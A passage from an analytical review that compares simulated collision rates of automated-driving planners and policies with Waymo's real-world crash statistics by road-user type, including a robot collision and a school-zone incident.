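Some simulators also make collisions unlikely by design. In Mertens and Buchholz's simulation, the software for each human-driven vehicle predicts several paths every 50 milliseconds and picks the fastest one that obeys the traffic rules and avoids a collision. Near misses are therefore the more useful measure there, though careful simulated drivers will keep those rare too. SUMMIT, an extension of the CARLA simulator, is closer to an unregulated crossing because it fills streets with dense traffic of different kinds of road users. But its road users also follow a motion model that steers them away from collisions, whereas a real driver may not be looking.

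### Simulated rates side by side

| Study | Agents | Share automated | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Zhang | Up to 10 cars and 15 delivery robots | All | Not stated | 4.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | 4 cars | All | Probably run | 0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 cars | Half | Probably run | 2% |
| *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* | Up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians | One car | 9-second scene | 2.0%, including 0.7% at fault |
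| Fang and colleagues | Vehicles only | 30% | Run | 11% ended in a collision or took too long |
| Davis and colleagues | One car-like agent and 40 obstacles | The one agent | Frame | 0.3% |
| Sisask and colleagues | Two vehicles in conflict | All | Encounter | 0 of 63 |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Vehicles only | All | Distance | One incident in 3 million km |
| Mertens and Buchholz | Up to 10 vehicles | 40% | Conflict | 0.1% near misses; no collision rate |

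The table can't be used to rank the methods, because some studies report collisions per frame, some per run and some per kilometer. The other road users also differ between studies. In two of the studies with the best results, every vehicle ran a copy of the same policy. The table omits SHRED because its tests combined collisions with progress and comfort in a single score.

Only Song and Zhang break down their collisions by pair of types, with 2.9% between cars and robots. Most of the other studies include only vehicles. The study with human data includes cyclists and pedestrians but does not report how many collisions involved them. The simulations therefore offer almost no evidence on which pairs of unequal agents collide most.

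### Planners at a two-lane roundabout

Lin and colleagues simulated a two-lane roundabout without signals. Their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. It discards any sequence whose estimated risk is above a threshold, which is stricter for encounters with human drivers. They compared it with two game-theoretic planners and a version without the adaptive risk check.

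| Collision rate | Four automated cars | Four automated and four human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower game | 16% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium | 11% | 29% |
| Tree search without the adaptive risk check | 13% | 17% |
| Tree search to a depth of 3 | 4% | 5% |
| Tree search to a depth of 8 | 0% | 2% |

With the deeper search, cars in mixed traffic averaged 5.2 m/s, about the same as with the game-theoretic planners, so slower driving does not explain the lower collision rate. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of runs. If each figure comes from 100 runs, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the 95% confidence interval around 2% is 0.2% to 7%. Chance could then explain the difference between 2% and 5%, but not the difference between 2% and 29%.

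Game-theoretic planners assume that other drivers choose sensibly, but Lin and colleagues argue that real drivers often don't. That may be why these planners did so badly in mixed traffic. But the mixed test also had eight vehicles instead of four, which raises the number of possible pairs from 6 to 28. Collisions rose by less than that, a factor of two to three. A fair test of the effect of human drivers would have used eight vehicles both with and without them.

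Near misses did not fall steadily as automation rose. With up to a third of the cars automated, 1.0% to 3.7% of post-encroachment times were below one second. The share was 3.7% with 42.8% automated, about 3.2% with roughly half, and 0.9% from two thirds upward. Near misses had therefore dropped by the time two thirds of the cars were automated, although about 44% of all pairs would still combine an automated car with a human driver. Such pairs are most common when about half the cars are automated, but their frequency alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

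The number of vehicles probably varied here as well, since a share of 42.8% looks like three cars in seven, and the lowest share tested, 20%, is impossible with seven cars. The paper also gives three different near-miss rates for full automation: 0%, 0.9% and 1.0%. The peak at intermediate shares is therefore weak evidence that partial automation is more dangerous than a low level of automation.

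The near-miss rates cannot have the same denominator as the collision rates. In mixed traffic, the Nash planner had a collision rate of 29% but a near-miss rate of 15.2%. Colliding cars leave no gap, so if both rates were shares of runs, the near-miss rate would be at least as high as the collision rate.

Lin and colleagues also changed parts of their own planner in mixed traffic:

| Change | Collision rate |
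|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Minimum distance of 1 m instead of 2 m | 9% |
| Minimum distance of 3 m instead of 2 m | 1% |
| Every car gets an equal share of the group's reward | 14% |
| Same uncertainty about human drivers in both lanes | 11% |
| No uncertainty about human drivers | 0% |

The full planner credits each car with what it adds to the group's result, averaged over all the orders in which the cars could have joined. It also models drivers in the outer lane as harder to predict than those in the inner lane. Lin and colleagues report that when the uncertainty was the same in both lanes, the cars became so cautious that they hesitated and blocked one another.

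The planner in the last row, which treated human drivers as perfectly predictable, had no collisions because its predictions came from the same formula that moved the simulated drivers. Lin and colleagues point out that this planner has no margin for real people who behave differently. Choosing a planner by its simulated collision rate alone would therefore mean picking the version least fit for the street.

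### One policy with different partners

The study with human data measured how much a policy's collision rate depends on who else is on the road. Its authors trained a policy through self-play with a very simple reward: one point for reaching the goal and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road. They then added a small penalty for driving unlike a person. A separate network learned to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and training minimized

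L + 0.075 × D,

where L is the usual self-play loss and D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The tests used nine-second recorded scenes. In some tests, copies of the policy controlled every road user. In others, the policy controlled one car, while the other road users either repeated their recorded movements or followed a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. The "hard" scenes are the 200 in which the car's path crossed other paths most often. The table gives all collisions, whoever was at fault.

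| Policy | Copies | Replayed people | Replayed people, hard scenes | Formula-driven vehicles, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 5.4% | Not tested |

The same policy collided in 0.2% or 6.0% of scenes, depending on the scenes and the partners. The policy trained only by imitation collided more often with copies of itself than with replayed recordings of people, while the self-play policies showed the opposite pattern. Its training used recordings and never included other vehicles that reacted to it.

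Training with human data mainly reduced the collisions that the car caused. Among replayed people, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, while all collisions fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%. Some of the remaining collisions were unavoidable, because replayed drivers can run into the car from behind. The policy trained with human data also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play alone. The slower driving may explain part of the improvement.

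Very low collision rates are hard to measure in the simulator. When the researchers rounded the human drivers' movements to the actions the simulator allows and replayed them, 0.4% of scenes had a collision, although the real drivers had not collided. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two policies may therefore come from the simulator as much as from the driving.

This is one of the few studies that also measured severity. For each at-fault collision, it used the momentum formula for two colliding masses to calculate the tested car's change of speed, adding 10% for a slight bounce. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of these collisions when training used self-play alone and in 2.0% when human data was added.

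That is good news for people in cars, but the measure does not reflect the danger to anyone outside them. With the masses used in the study, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h changes speed by only 2.6 km/h, or 1.6 mph. The collision would rank among the mildest, even though the pedestrian would be more likely than not to be seriously injured. The pedestrian's change of speed, about 52 km/h, would be a better measure, and the researchers can calculate it from the figures they already have by swapping the two masses.

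### Waymo's crashes by road-user type

Street records do separate pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles. The largest set for automated cars comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. The company compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The table includes every crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault.

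| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The ranges in the last column account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures. Even at the cautious end of these ranges, Waymo's cars injured far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers, but Waymo does not break these down by type of road user.

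The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If this adjustment applies equally to pedestrians, the expected number without it would be about 63 instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89%.

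Other differences are harder to remove. The human group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which is appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. Waymo lacks the data to match the two groups by time of day. Its comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it would miss a cyclist who swerved to avoid one and fell. The human figures have the same gap.

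Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the overall result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash descriptions that companies had to send to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the incidents, and 15% of those involving pedestrians, met this standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, Streetsblog USA (2026) reports, very close to the 82% in Waymo's own data.

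Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where inconsistent police reporting may have affected the comparison, according to Streetsblog USA. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, which AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* attributes partly to the small sample. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

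Teoh and colleagues' method requires judgment, and the descriptions come from the companies. They also note that many of the cars were empty. An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, so it will tend to have fewer injury crashes than a car with a driver, even if it crashes as often. This weakens the comparison for crashes between vehicles, but it matters much less for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who are usually the ones hurt.

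Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear ones. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, and that Waymo's cars ran into others 91% less often. Braking readily for pedestrians might have been expected to cause more crashes from behind, moving some of the harm to the people following the car, but these crashes were less frequent.

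Waymo was rarely to blame for its worst crashes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed the company's 45 most serious crashes over several months up to 2025. It judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of a software error.

None of these figures separate crossings with signals from those without. Waymo's record is strong evidence that an automated car can injure fewer vulnerable road users in ordinary city traffic, but it does not show how the cars perform where nothing assigns priority, or how they would deal with large numbers of delivery robots.

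### A delivery robot and a child

A car and a robot can misjudge each other even at low speed, as when a Waymo car hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot in December 2024. According to the federal report, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9560*, the robot was crossing against a don't-walk signal and stopped in the leftmost lane of the street. The car began to turn right into the street's rightmost lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 mph.

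A Waymo spokesperson said that the car's software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that it drives more cautiously around pedestrians and children, according to a TechCrunch article in the AI Incident Database. The car braked hard before the impact. A remote human supervisor was controlling the robot, as was still Serve's practice at intersections. The car and the robot stayed stuck together for about a minute. TechCrunch reported no damage to either one, but Waymo's federal report lists some damage to both.

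At 4 mph, the standard car could stop in about 40 cm, including the distance it travelled during its delay. The difficulty was predicting that a stationary robot was about to move.

Waymo's injury figures leave out this collision because nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* lists the company Serve Robotics as the harmed party. Song and Zhang's simulation would have counted the collision the same as any other. Street records based on injuries therefore miss nearly all harm to robots, and a simulated collision rate cannot separate that harm from harm to people.

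The evidence on delivery robots consists mostly of single cases, such as the bus accident in Tallinn and the injury claims in Arizona. The accounts do not include how far the robots had traveled or how many roads they had crossed, so a collision rate cannot be calculated from them.

The second collision occurred in January 2026, when a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a 9-year-old in a school zone. Teoh and colleagues report that the child had minor injuries and that the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

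A collision rate would count this collision only as a failure, but the braking probably prevented a much worse injury. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph lowers the risk of serious injury from about 13% to 3% according to Monfort and Mueller's formula, which is only a rough guide here because it does not cover children.

The approach speed mattered just as much. If the car braked as hard as the standard car, it covered about 3.2 m while slowing to 6 mph and needed another 45 cm to stop. If it had arrived at 20 mph and braked over the same 3.2 m, it would have hit the child at about 12 mph, twice as fast. A planner that slowed to 15 mph near a school would have stopped the car in time.

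Collision rates don't measure what a car does after an impact, which can also affect how badly someone is hurt. Teoh and colleagues describe a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car then dragged the person, probably making the injuries worse.

### How far apart the two rates are

A rough conversion shows how far simulated collision rates are from street rates. In the study with human data, 10,000 scenes of nine seconds add up to 25 hours of driving. A collision rate of 2.0% means 200 collisions in that time, or eight an hour. If the car averaged 30 km/h, it would collide once every 3.75 km.

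The most comparable street figure includes minor contacts as well as injuries. Teoh and colleagues found 977 separate incidents involving highly automated vehicles from all companies in federal reports up to the end of 2024. Over roughly the same period, Waymo's driverless cars covered 50 million miles (80 million km), according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in all 977 incidents, their rate would have been one every 82,000 km. The simulated rate is more than 20,000 times as high.

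The simulated rate of one collision every few minutes does not imply that a car on the street would collide that often. The rate comes from a small research policy without the backup systems of a commercial car, and the replayed road users could not move out of its way. The simulation also counted any overlap between two outlines as a collision, whereas a street collision is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it.

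Conflicts are also more frequent in simulation. At Lin and colleagues' roundabout, four cars arrived at once in every run, while a robotaxi drives many miles without a close encounter. This cannot explain the whole gap. If only one mile in a thousand brought a Waymo car into conflict with a pedestrian, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include 271,300 conflicts, and its seven injury crashes would amount to one per 39,000 conflicts or so. Song and Zhang's rate of 2.9% for cars and robots is about one in 34. Some of the remaining difference arises because most low-speed contacts injure nobody, but a factor of more than a thousand is too large for this to be the only reason.

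Simulated rates are useful for comparing two methods in the same simulator, with the same partners and the same denominator. They are much less useful for showing that a car is safe enough for the street, because the tests are too short. At Waymo's rate of one injury crash with a pedestrian every 39 million miles, a simulator would have to run about 830 million nine-second scenes at 30 km/h to produce one such crash on average. In a test of 10,000 scenes, even a policy a thousand times as dangerous would probably not injure a pedestrian.
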